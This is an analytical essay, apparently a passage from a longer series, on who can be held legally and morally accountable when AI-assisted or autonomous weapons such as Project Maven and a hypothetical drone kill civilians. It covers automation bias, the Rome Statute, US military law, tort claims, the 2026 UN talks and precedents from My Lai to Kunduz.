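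Dividing knowledge among several people is more dangerous. Suppose the engineers know that their model sometimes confuses pipes with rockets, the analyst knows that this picture is blurry, and the commander knows that nobody has seen a rocket truck on this road for a week. Anyone who knew all three facts would hold fire, but each person knows only one and may reasonably assume that the others have done their jobs.

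The commander, though, can stop the strike alone, and it is her job to ask how reliable the label is. Lukas Filler's chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, therefore argues that a long chain does not dilute responsibility. It holds developers responsible for the flaws they could foresee, operators for how they use the system, and commanders for authorizing the attack.

Investigators still have to find these people, which Cullen thinks could be difficult. But Manson told Hendrix that Maven could make strikes easier to reconstruct because it tags every piece of data. A log might show that the analyst accepted the pickup after four seconds, which a paper file could not. As Filler points out, however, a record is only evidence, and someone still has to use it to hold a person to account.

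### Thirty-six seconds for each target

Whether the analyst and the commander could reasonably have acted otherwise depends partly on how long they had. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour and one person reviews them, each target gets 36 seconds. In general,

seconds per target = 3,600 × reviewers / targets per hour

The army wants to go faster than that. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that its leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The targeting cell Probasco studied had about 20 people. At that rate, each decision would get 72 seconds if all 20 did nothing but review targets, or 3.6 seconds if one commander had to rule on every target.

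Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. An intelligence official told Manson that with language models added, the military could hit 5,000 targets a day.

Careful review is possible even with many targets. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Staff may also have prepared many of the Iranian targets before the war. But saving staff is one of Maven's main attractions. Probasco found that her cell of 20 could match a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 people. Somebody decides how many people the army leaves to review targets, and whether the review means anything depends on that number.

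Some of the time saved was probably never spent on judgment. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven in its early years, as saying that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If he was right, a target that used to take 20 minutes got 36 seconds of analysis, and software could do the rest without reducing that time. But gathering the data by hand may have been how analysts noticed that two sources disagreed.

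CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can check the AI's labels on screen. But CSIS doesn't measure how well users check them.

The officer's "Accept. Accept. Accept." doesn't show how well reviewers catch mistakes either. Suppose 10 flags in every 100 are wrong. A perfect reviewer accepts the 90 correct ones. A reviewer who rejects 10 at random also accepts 90, but on average nine of those are wrong. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing how many wrong flags each one rejects. Manson told Hendrix that a proper assessment would also require the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to vet each target.

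### What experiments show about trusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, or to miss problems because the machine didn't report them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, describes the experiment closest to targeting. Volunteers briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of the images without its marking and decide whether to fire a missile. After they chose, a robot gave its opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

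Training may reduce overreliance on AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also from 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly too wary of it, while those with a little knowledge trusted it too much. This excess trust leveled off among those who knew the most.

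The best-known study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999), tested students on a simulated flight task with or without a computer monitoring their instruments. Students with the computer missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3 percent of the same events. When the computer recommended something that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

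None of these volunteers were trained targeters with lives at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to Maven. Still, human approval probably catches fewer mistakes than the formal requirement for it would lead people to expect. Kraus reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, and that the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Maven's improvement since then could make human review even less effective, because reviewers have much less reason to look closely at a model that is nearly always right.

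*From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, points out that operators can, at least in principle, verify a machine's identification of an object such as a truck. A language model's plan or prediction is harder to check because it concerns events that haven't happened yet.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, partly excuses the analyst but makes the analyst's superiors more responsible. Researchers have documented the bias for decades, so an officer who gives one analyst 100 targets an hour should expect the analyst to stop finding mistakes.

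### When the nearest person takes the blame

An analyst in this position may be the one who is punished. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

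One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a confusing situation. They made serious errors and received much of the blame. Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying, then returned control to them at the worst moment.

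ChatGPT came close to this idea when it called human approval a possible "juridical buffer" that keeps up the appearance of accountability. DeepSeek described a world in which people blame every death on an algorithm. On Elish's account, an inquiry would instead find a culprit quickly and stop there. The analyst would lose his career for accepting the pickup, and the inquiry would not examine who gave him 36 seconds.

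That is misplaced blame, and it can exist without an accountability gap. If the officer who set the pace knew that reviewers were missing mistakes, that officer could fairly answer for the farmer's death, and the inquiry has picked the wrong person. Filler describes a similar pattern he calls "moral car washing", where senior leaders plead ignorance or lack of control while people below them are held accountable. A reformer worried about this should protect analysts and look further up the chain, since adding another human approver might only add another person to blame.

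### When the weapon chooses

So far a person has approved every strike, but this may not last. Kraus quotes General Chris Donahue, who expanded the use of Maven to support Ukraine, as saying "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Manson reports that at least two secret systems, one in the air and one in the water, already have AI targeting software and could find, select and kill targets on their own. They are meant to defend Taiwan.

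The argument about unforeseeable acts applies to weapons like these. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict. Holding either of them responsible would then be unfair, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

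Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* applies this kind of reasoning to war. He starts from the premise that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He then considers who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, and rules out each candidate.

1. **The programmer.** If the programmer warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are the programmer's. Sparrow compares this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
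2. **The commander.** Armies already hold officers responsible for weapons that sometimes miss. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, the officer's orders no longer determine whom it kills, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer.
3. **The machine.** Responsibility, in Sparrow's view, requires that punishment make sense, and a machine cannot suffer.

He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because no one is left to hold responsible. The argument applies regardless of how many people are involved, whether a captain with one jammed drone or a headquarters of thousands.

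Sparrow's argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. He had in mind machines that act for their own reasons, which is why comparing them to grown children makes some sense. The comparison is much weaker for a drone that matches shapes against a description of a rocket truck.

### The person who launched it

The strongest objections to the argument for an accountability gap concern the commander. In his 2019 paper *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich argues that the case for a gap wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. The captain did not choose the farmer's pickup as a target, but could have decided not to use the drone, given it a smaller area to search, or kept it away from villages.

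Even when nobody can predict which attack will go wrong, tests may show how often to expect mistakes. Suppose they show that one in 50 of the vehicles a drone attacks will be civilian. Over 100 independent attacks, the expected number of such mistakes is two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A captain who has seen the test results and orders those attacks cannot claim that a resulting civilian death was unforeseeable.

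*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* bases its argument on the same point. Filler argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, so they must not use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand it, and those who authorize it anyway are culpable. He compares them to a navy captain who is asleep when her crew negligently hits another ship. The navy removes her from command because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her.

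Filler doesn't conclude that commanders should avoid AI. If a well-constrained system would spare more civilians than tired soldiers could, refusing to use it also causes avoidable deaths, and the commander is responsible for that choice too.

His naval example has a limit, because the captain loses her command but nobody treats her as though she had rammed the other ship on purpose. Someone who launches an unpredictable weapon may likewise be responsible for taking a reckless risk without being a murderer. Whether a court could convict them of anything is a separate question.

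Other replies are weaker because they describe what ought to happen. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, insists that there must be commanders and analysts who answer for a strike even if no human explicitly decided on it. The ICRC holds that individuals and warring parties remain responsible for the effects of any weapon or computer program they use. A critic could agree with both principles and still doubt that anyone will enforce them.

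Given these replies, Sparrow's argument holds only in unusual cases, where the army tested the drone properly, the captain used it within its limits, and it still failed in a way that nobody had reason to expect. There may be no one to blame for a death in such a case, but the same is true when a conventional missile veers off course because of a hidden crack in a fin. Once a failure has happened a few times, people have reason to expect it again.

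The many-hands argument is stronger. Himmelreich and Filler can hold a commander responsible if he knew or should have known of the danger, but an organization can make this hard to establish, even by accident. For example, the vendor might keep the full test results, the analyst might never learn the error rate, and the commander might see only targets that someone has already validated. Filler would answer that somebody chose this arrangement, and he is probably right. But several people may have contributed to that choice too. A budget office might have cut the number of analysts, a general might have demanded more targets, and a contracting officer might have accepted the vendor's two-page summary of the tests.

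The Pentagon can stop this by making one named person responsible for the whole arrangement, including the error rate, the number of reviewers and the time they get. If it requires that person's signature before anyone can use the system, an inquiry into the farmer's death can start with that person. Otherwise, the series may be right about Maven, even though a human approves every strike.

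## Whom the law can reach after an unlawful killing

An inquiry can start with the person who signed for a weapon, but a court needs an offense that fits what that person did and usually proof of what they knew. In Part 2 of the Fair Observer series, ChatGPT listed people who might take the blame but didn't explain how a case against any of them would go.

Suppose the jammed drone's software mistook the farmer's pipes for rockets after a sergeant typed in the target description and launched the drone on his captain's orders. Army tests had shown that one in every 50 vehicles it attacked would be civilian, the error rate in the earlier example. That morning a patrol had reported farmers hauling pipe along the road, but the captain had not read the report.

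The captain probably broke the duty to take feasible precautions, since reading the report would have taken her two minutes. That breach makes the attack unlawful, but it isn't enough alone to make her guilty of a crime.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, lists two war crimes that come closest to this case. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

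Prosecutors must also prove a state of mind, called the mental element. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events.

The captain meant to hit rocket trucks. She knew there was a 2 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle instead, but that is far short of knowing it would happen, so the ICC could not convict her of either crime. It could convict a captain who told the drone to attack every pickup in the valley, and the drone's autonomy would be no defense.

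The dispute is about the cases in between. A person is reckless if she knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if she misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The captain was negligent because she had not read the report, but she might have been reckless if she had read it and launched anyway.

ICC judges have interpreted Article 30 as excluding recklessness. But when the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, it held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, though not negligently. Some lawyers think the ICC could still move toward that standard, because Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided". For now, a captain who read the report and launched anyway might be guilty under the Galić standard but would probably be acquitted at the ICC.

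A general who orders 500 attacks with the same drone can be practically certain that civilians will die by mistake, just as anyone who plans a long bombing campaign knows that some bombs will hit the wrong building. But a court would probably not find that he intended to attack civilians, because it would judge each attack by what he knew about that target. His certainty is much more relevant to whether he took feasible precautions, though the Rome Statute does not make failing to take them a war crime in itself. So international criminal law is weakest against frequent, predictable and unwanted mistakes, and a mass-produced autonomous weapon would most likely kill civilians through such mistakes.

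A robot cannot form intent, and a post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC argues that this may make a crime impossible to establish. Prosecutors would look for intent in the people who used the robot, but nobody on the captain's side ever looked at the pickup. With an ordinary missile, a prosecutor can ask the person who chose the target what they saw on the screen, whereas here no one had any belief about the vehicle, guilty or innocent.

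### The sergeant, the captain and the drone

The sergeant who operated the drone is the easiest to clear. To convict him, a prosecutor would have to show that he meant to attack civilians or knew that he was doing so. He typed in a description of rocket trucks and believed the drone would find them. His case would be different if the link had stayed up and he had recognized the pipes in time to call off the attack but let it continue.

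For the commander, prosecutors have another route that doesn't require her to have intended anything. Command responsibility, in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, makes military commanders criminally liable for crimes by their forces. The court would have to find that:

1. forces under her effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
2. she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to;
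3. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities; and
4. the crime resulted from her failure to control those forces properly.

"Should have known" is close to negligence, so the unread report would finally count against the commander. But the case fails at the first element because nobody under her command committed a crime. The sergeant lacked the necessary intent, and the drone can neither form intent nor be tried by the ICC, which has jurisdiction only over human beings.

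The other elements also make no sense if the drone is treated as a subordinate. A commander can warn soldiers, discipline them or hand them over to prosecutors. She can take a drone out of service, but that is more like recalling a faulty car than punishing a soldier. It makes more sense to treat the drone as a weapon, in which case her liability again depends on her own state of mind under Article 30.

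Command responsibility would still apply if a human subordinate used the drone to commit a crime. Suppose the sergeant, angry about a friend's death, had secretly changed the target description to cover every pickup. The captain could be guilty if she should have noticed and could have stopped him.

Even then, conviction is not easy. In 2016, the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba became the first commander the court convicted under Article 28. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not allowed enough for the limits he faced in commanding troops in another country.

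### Engineers, buyers and politicians

The developer is harder to prosecute. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is generally guilty only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who failed to include enough pictures of farm vehicles in the training data had no such purpose. Someone must also have committed a crime that she helped with, and a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. She may have finished her work in peacetime, years before this war began. The ICC cannot try her company.

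The procurement official may have known more. Even if he saw the one-in-50 figure and bought the drone anyway, or waived a test to meet a deadline, a prosecutor would still have to prove a criminal purpose. The captain's later decision to launch also came between the official's approval and the deaths. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Tim McFarland values legal reviews of new weapons as a form of accountability before anyone uses them, although complex autonomous machines are technically hard to review. An official who skips a review may lose his job or break his country's rules, but skipping it is not a war crime.

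Article 28 has a separate test for civilian superiors, including political leaders, which is harder to meet. They must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and the crimes must concern activities within their effective responsibility and control. A defense secretary who demanded faster attacks and ignored clear reports that troops were murdering civilians could meet this test. If the demand led only to more honest mistakes, the secretary could not meet it, because again there would be no underlying crime.

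### What American military law offers

The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). President Clinton signed it in 2000, but the Bush administration told the UN in 2002 that the country would not join. The ICC can still claim jurisdiction over Americans for crimes on the territory of a member state, though Washington disputes this. An American captain is much more likely to face a court-martial under the Uniform Code of Military Justice than an ICC trial.

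The code covers more states of mind than the Rome Statute does. Murder includes killing by an inherently dangerous act that shows wanton disregard for human life. Involuntary manslaughter requires only culpable negligence, a serious kind of carelessness, and negligent homicide requires only simple negligence. The code also punishes dereliction of duty, which doesn't require a death.

The unread report could therefore support a charge. The prosecutor would have to prove that a reasonable officer would have read it, that reading it would have changed the attack, and that the captain did not simply make an honest mistake while doing her lawful duty.

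The army's standards would weigh heavily in that trial. If the army, in its manual, permitted attacks with a 2 percent error rate and told officers to rely on the drone's description of a rocket truck, the captain could reasonably say that she had done what the army considered careful. Convicting an officer who follows the army's instructions therefore becomes harder as the army officially accepts more error.

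The Uniform Code of Military Justice has no general offense of command responsibility like Article 28 of the Rome Statute. Prosecutors can charge a superior with taking part in a crime or with dereliction of duty. Congress wrote a "should have known" standard into the law for military commissions, which try foreign detainees, so the United States can apply a stricter rule to an enemy commander than to its own commanders. The federal War Crimes Act also wouldn't help much, because it excludes collateral damage and deaths incident to a lawful attack.

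A 2021 law moved the decision to prosecute murder and manslaughter from commanders to independent military prosecutors. Commanders still decide whether to prosecute many lesser charges, including dereliction of duty, which is probably the charge that fits the captain best.

### Suing the government and the manufacturer

The farmer's widow may want money, or just an official finding of what happened. A civil court doesn't usually require proof of intent, so in theory she could win a lawsuit even if a criminal prosecution would fail.

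A plaintiff in an American court would first face sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many negligence claims, with exceptions. One covers "combatant activities" in time of war. Another covers claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this exception applies even if the negligence took place in the United States, so it would cover a programmer's mistake in California. A third protects decisions that involve policy judgment, which might include the choice to buy a drone or accept its error rate.

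Suing the captain personally would not help the widow, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant in place of an employee who was doing her job. The same exceptions would then apply.

A victim's relative might ask only for a declaration that the killing was unlawful. The family of Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber sought one after an American drone strike killed the two men in Yemen in 2012. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case, holding that the wisdom of a military strike is a political question that judges may not decide. One of the judges complained in a separate opinion that nobody else was properly checking the drone program either.

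The manufacturer has no sovereign immunity of its own, but courts have given contractors related protections. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because he couldn't open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about but the government didn't.

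Under this test, a drone maker would have a defense if it told the army about the pipes, but not if it hid the problem. This gives companies a good reason to disclose error rates. But if the company was honest and the army is immune, the widow gets nothing from either.

The nearest precedent is *Koohi v. United States*. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's computerized Aegis air defense system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because the deaths arose from combat. The widow's case over the drone strike on the pickup is no stronger than theirs.

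She might receive a voluntary payment. In 2019 Congress authorized up to $3 million a year for payments to civilians harmed by American military operations. A payment is not an admission of fault, and she couldn't sue to get one.

### When the state itself is responsible

International law also makes states responsible for their own wrongful acts, even if no individual is guilty. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. An army is an organ of the state, so the captain's launch is attributable to the United States, whatever she was thinking.

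The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States ratified, makes a warring party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states in a UN expert group agreed in 2022 that the state is responsible for a wrongful act involving an autonomous weapon.

The widow, or a government acting for her, would still have to prove a breach. The unread report would help, because the state had information that its forces could feasibly have used. If the patrol had never seen the farmers, the United States could argue that its forces had made a reasonable mistake and so had broken no rule. McFarland seems right to conclude that autonomy doesn't greatly change the law of state responsibility, but that this law alone is unlikely to restrain violations well enough.

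The greater difficulty is finding a court. The widow can't take the United States to the International Court of Justice, where only states can bring cases, and her government can do so only if the United States has consented in some form. After the airliner disaster, Iran brought a case under treaties that both countries had joined. They settled in 1996, about eight years after the missile hit, without a court having found anyone at fault. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million but did not admit liability.

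### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed making such payments a legal duty. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon can cause what amounts to a serious violation of humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, leaving no war criminal to convict. She would hold states that use these weapons strictly liable, as domestic law does for some dangerous activities. Someone who stores explosives, for example, may have to pay for an explosion even if they were careful, because they chose the dangerous activity and benefit from it.

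Her 2022 article *War Torts* goes further, proposing to make states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whether or not autonomous weapons are involved. War crimes law would still apply, much as a drunk driver can face both prosecution and a claim for damages.

Under this system, the widow would need to prove only that the American drone killed her husband and sons. She would not need the captain's emails, the test results or an explanation of why the software detected rockets. This would avoid most of the problems of proof described above, and it would also cover drone failures nobody could have expected.

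Crootof also hopes that having to pay would make states more careful, but the payments may be too small to have much effect. Suppose the United States carried out 1,000 attacks with the one-in-50 drone, and each of the 20 mistaken attacks killed three people. At $300,000 per death, the amount the 1996 settlement provided for each wage earner on the airliner, the United States would owe $18 million for the 60 deaths. That is about 0.03 percent of the $54.6 billion requested for DAWG. The Pentagon might worry much more about a public record of 20 mistaken attacks than about the payments.

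The payments also raise a moral objection, that a rich state could treat them as a fee for killing civilians. This would be a serious problem if payment replaced prosecution, but Crootof wants to keep both. The political objection is stronger, because the states that use these weapons most would owe the most money and would have to agree to the system first.

### Does the law have a gap?

Human Rights Watch made the best-known legal case against these weapons in *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It describes much the same obstacles: machines can't form criminal intent, commanders may be unable to foresee or punish the machines' actions, and immunities protect armed forces and manufacturers from lawsuits. It concedes that someone who deliberately used such a weapon to kill civilians could be guilty. It finds compensation without proof of fault inadequate,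 because paying a victim doesn't identify or condemn a wrongdoer, and it calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch extended its argument about accountability to policing in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), which the organization published after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, repeats the argument that autonomous weapons' opacity and unpredictability would make it difficult to hold individual operators or developers accountable.

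Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of armed conflict, argued in 2013, as Himmelreich later did, that whoever decides to use the weapon can still be responsible. A commander who knowingly fields one that can't tell civilians from combatants may be a war criminal. The United States and Russia take a similar position in diplomacy, opposing new binding rules because they say existing law is enough (Al-Monitor, 2026).

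Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, told Invezz (*Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*, 2026) that states have already agreed that humans must retain responsibility, because machines cannot be held accountable for violations. But he thinks the existing legal routes are hard to use because states haven't settled how some of the rules apply to autonomous weapons, the systems are unpredictable, many people contribute to them, and investigators may be unable to trace what happened inside the software. Logs could help, though he cautions that their practical implications are poorly understood.

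The disagreement about settling the rules matters because war crimes and state responsibility both depend on them. If lawyers can't agree how much a captain must check before she launches a drone, they can't agree whether she broke the law. This is the first lesson in the ICRC's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023), based on a SIPRI report.

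Human Rights Watch is right that a court applying international criminal law would probably convict nobody for the farmer's death. The law requires intent, so the court would probably also convict nobody if the captain had fired an ordinary missile after the same careless preparation. Autonomy makes the problem worse by removing the person who looked at the target, along with the evidence of what anyone believed.

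States could close a gap in criminal law without banning autonomous weapons. They could make it a crime to launch one recklessly, or extend command responsibility to cover weapons as well as soldiers. American military law shows that a state can punish negligence in war. The case for a ban therefore needs further support, such as evidence that states won't close the gap or that these weapons would kill too many civilians even if someone were always held accountable.

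### Where the UN talks stand

Informal UN talks on these weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members created a formal group of governmental experts in 2016, and the group first met in 2017. DeepSeek's later answer, in Part 1 of the Fair Observer series, mistakenly dates the UN process from 2016. The answer is correct that the process had produced no binding agreement, and there is still none.

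The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its December working draft, holds states, warring parties and individuals responsible for their decisions about these weapons "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The draft agrees with DeepSeek that no algorithm can be prosecuted, but draws the opposite conclusion.

The draft would also have states:

- operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command;
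- train people in what the weapons can and can't do;
- give operators controls they can understand; and
- investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law.

The investigation rule would have mattered most to the farmer's widow. But the army would still be investigating itself, and the draft gives victims no right to compensation.

In a March statement to the group, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the language on responsibility but argued that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

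By July the draft also required the weapons' operation to be traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). This would have helped with the evidence that Boulanin worries about, since an investigator could have found out what led the drone to the pickup. But the final report left out both requirements, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

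The accountability language apparently became weaker as well. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session, the chair said he had reduced one paragraph to its essence to avoid "interfering in internal matters". This was probably the paragraph on investigations. Armenia's delegate welcomed the fact that the revised draft still included human responsibility and accountability.

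The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. Shortly before, Turkey said it understood the agreed elements to create no new legal obligations, according to another UN transcript. So the text may describe good practice for states, but a court could not convict the captain or order compensation based on it.

The treaty's members then met in November for a review conference in Geneva. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted support from well over half of the 128 members. But the conference works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

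On November 21 the conference settled for a weaker mandate. Countries will spend two years "elaborating" an instrument, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

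Supporters of a treaty could also pursue it through the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution calling for negotiations. States negotiated the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions in much the same way, outside the consensus process. The United States joined neither, and it would not be bound by a treaty on autonomous weapons that it refused to join.

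## Whether powerful states were ever held to account

New rules for these weapons would matter little if powerful states never punish their own people for breaking the old ones. DeepSeek's later answer, in Part 1 of the Fair Observer series, makes this charge about Vietnam, Iraq and the drone strikes after September 11, and concludes that accountability for the powerful "has never been real". Its examples are fairly easy to check, but all of them are American, so at most they show how one powerful state has behaved.

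### My Lai

On March 16, 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Army investigators put the number of dead at 347. The Vietnamese government puts it at 504, including deaths in a neighboring hamlet, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *William Calley Jr. and the My Lai Massacre*.

The army charged 25 officers and enlisted men, some with taking part in the killing and others with covering it up. Only six stood trial, and military juries acquitted all but Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader. *Calley v. Callaway* (1975), the Fifth Circuit appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, describes how he ordered a private to shoot a group of villagers and then joined in. A court-martial found him guilty of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to life at hard labor.

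A general soon cut Calley's sentence to 20 years, and the secretary of the army later cut it to ten. Calley spent less than four years in custody, mostly under house arrest. As many as 22 other soldiers who had been at My Lai escaped charges because they had already left the army. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1955 that the military could not court-martial people who had left the service for what they did while serving.

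Prosecutors had less success against Calley's superiors. They argued that Captain Ernest Medina, his company commander, was criminally negligent for failing to stop the slaughter. The jury acquitted Medina in 68 minutes, and one juror told Time he was "delighted with the verdict". Colonel Oran Henderson, the highest-ranking officer to stand trial, was acquitted of cover-up charges. The army also charged the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, with dereliction of duty. According to Time, it dropped the charge because it had no evidence that he had deliberately hidden the massacre, but it took away one of his two stars for failing to report what he knew.

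The army charged a two-star general and tried a colonel over My Lai, but it convicted no one above the rank of lieutenant. The statement in DeepSeek's answer that no senior American official was prosecuted is true only of civilian leaders.

### Abu Ghraib

DeepSeek's answer is more accurate about Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards tortured and humiliated detainees in 2003. It refers to "a handful of low-level convictions", and Fox News (2015) reports 11. The highest-ranking of the 11 was Staff Sergeant Ivan Frederick, who served about three years of an eight-year sentence. Corporal Charles Graner was sentenced to ten years.

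Lieutenant Colonel Steven Jordan was the only officer to face a court-martial. The jury acquitted him of failing to supervise the soldiers but convicted him of disobeying an order not to discuss the investigation. In January 2008 a general threw out that conviction and gave him an administrative reprimand.

Four other officers received administrative punishments. The army demoted Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, who ran the American prisons in Iraq, for dereliction of duty and an unrelated allegation of shoplifting. But according to VOA, the army also said that nothing she did or failed to do specifically contributed to the abuse.

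The victims also went to court. In 2012 a company that had supplied interpreters agreed to pay $5.28 million to settle with 71 former detainees. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered CACI, a contractor that supplied interrogators, to pay three more men $42 million. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 but threw it out on August 28, after the Supreme Court sharply narrowed the 1789 law under which the men had sued. This account comes from *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the men. CACI denies wrongdoing. On November 30 the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, Common Dreams reports.

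### Air strikes after 2001

DeepSeek's figure of "zero prosecutions" for the commanders who authorized drone strikes away from active battlefields appears to be right. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, received the best-known prison sentence connected with the drone program, for leaking documents about it.

The US military has paid some victims of its air strikes and ground operations. According to The Intercept (2020), in 2019 it made 65 condolence payments in Afghanistan and accepted as credible reports that its operations had killed 132 Afghan civilians and injured about 91. One payment can cover several people, so these figures don't show how many victims were not compensated. The casualty figures also leave out any deaths the military did not accept, and critics say it accepts far too few.

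The Pentagon then almost stopped making condolence payments. Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* counts none in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, although Congress had authorized $3 million a year. The end of the war in Afghanistan may explain part of the drop, but many earlier victims were still asking for payment.

Official death counts can also change years later. The Pentagon's report on 2021 added ten deaths from strikes in Syria between 2018 and 2020 that earlier reports had left out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Four of those deaths were from a 2019 strike at Baghuz. The defense secretary had ordered a general to review that strike after *The New York Times* investigated it.

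### A hospital in Kunduz and a car in Kabul

Two strikes not named in DeepSeek's answer are more relevant to autonomous weapons. In both, a crew hit the wrong target, and investigators blamed a chain of errors.

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for more than half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for an insurgent-controlled building about 400 meters away. They had trouble with the coordinates, searched the area for a building that matched a description from troops on the ground, and found the hospital.

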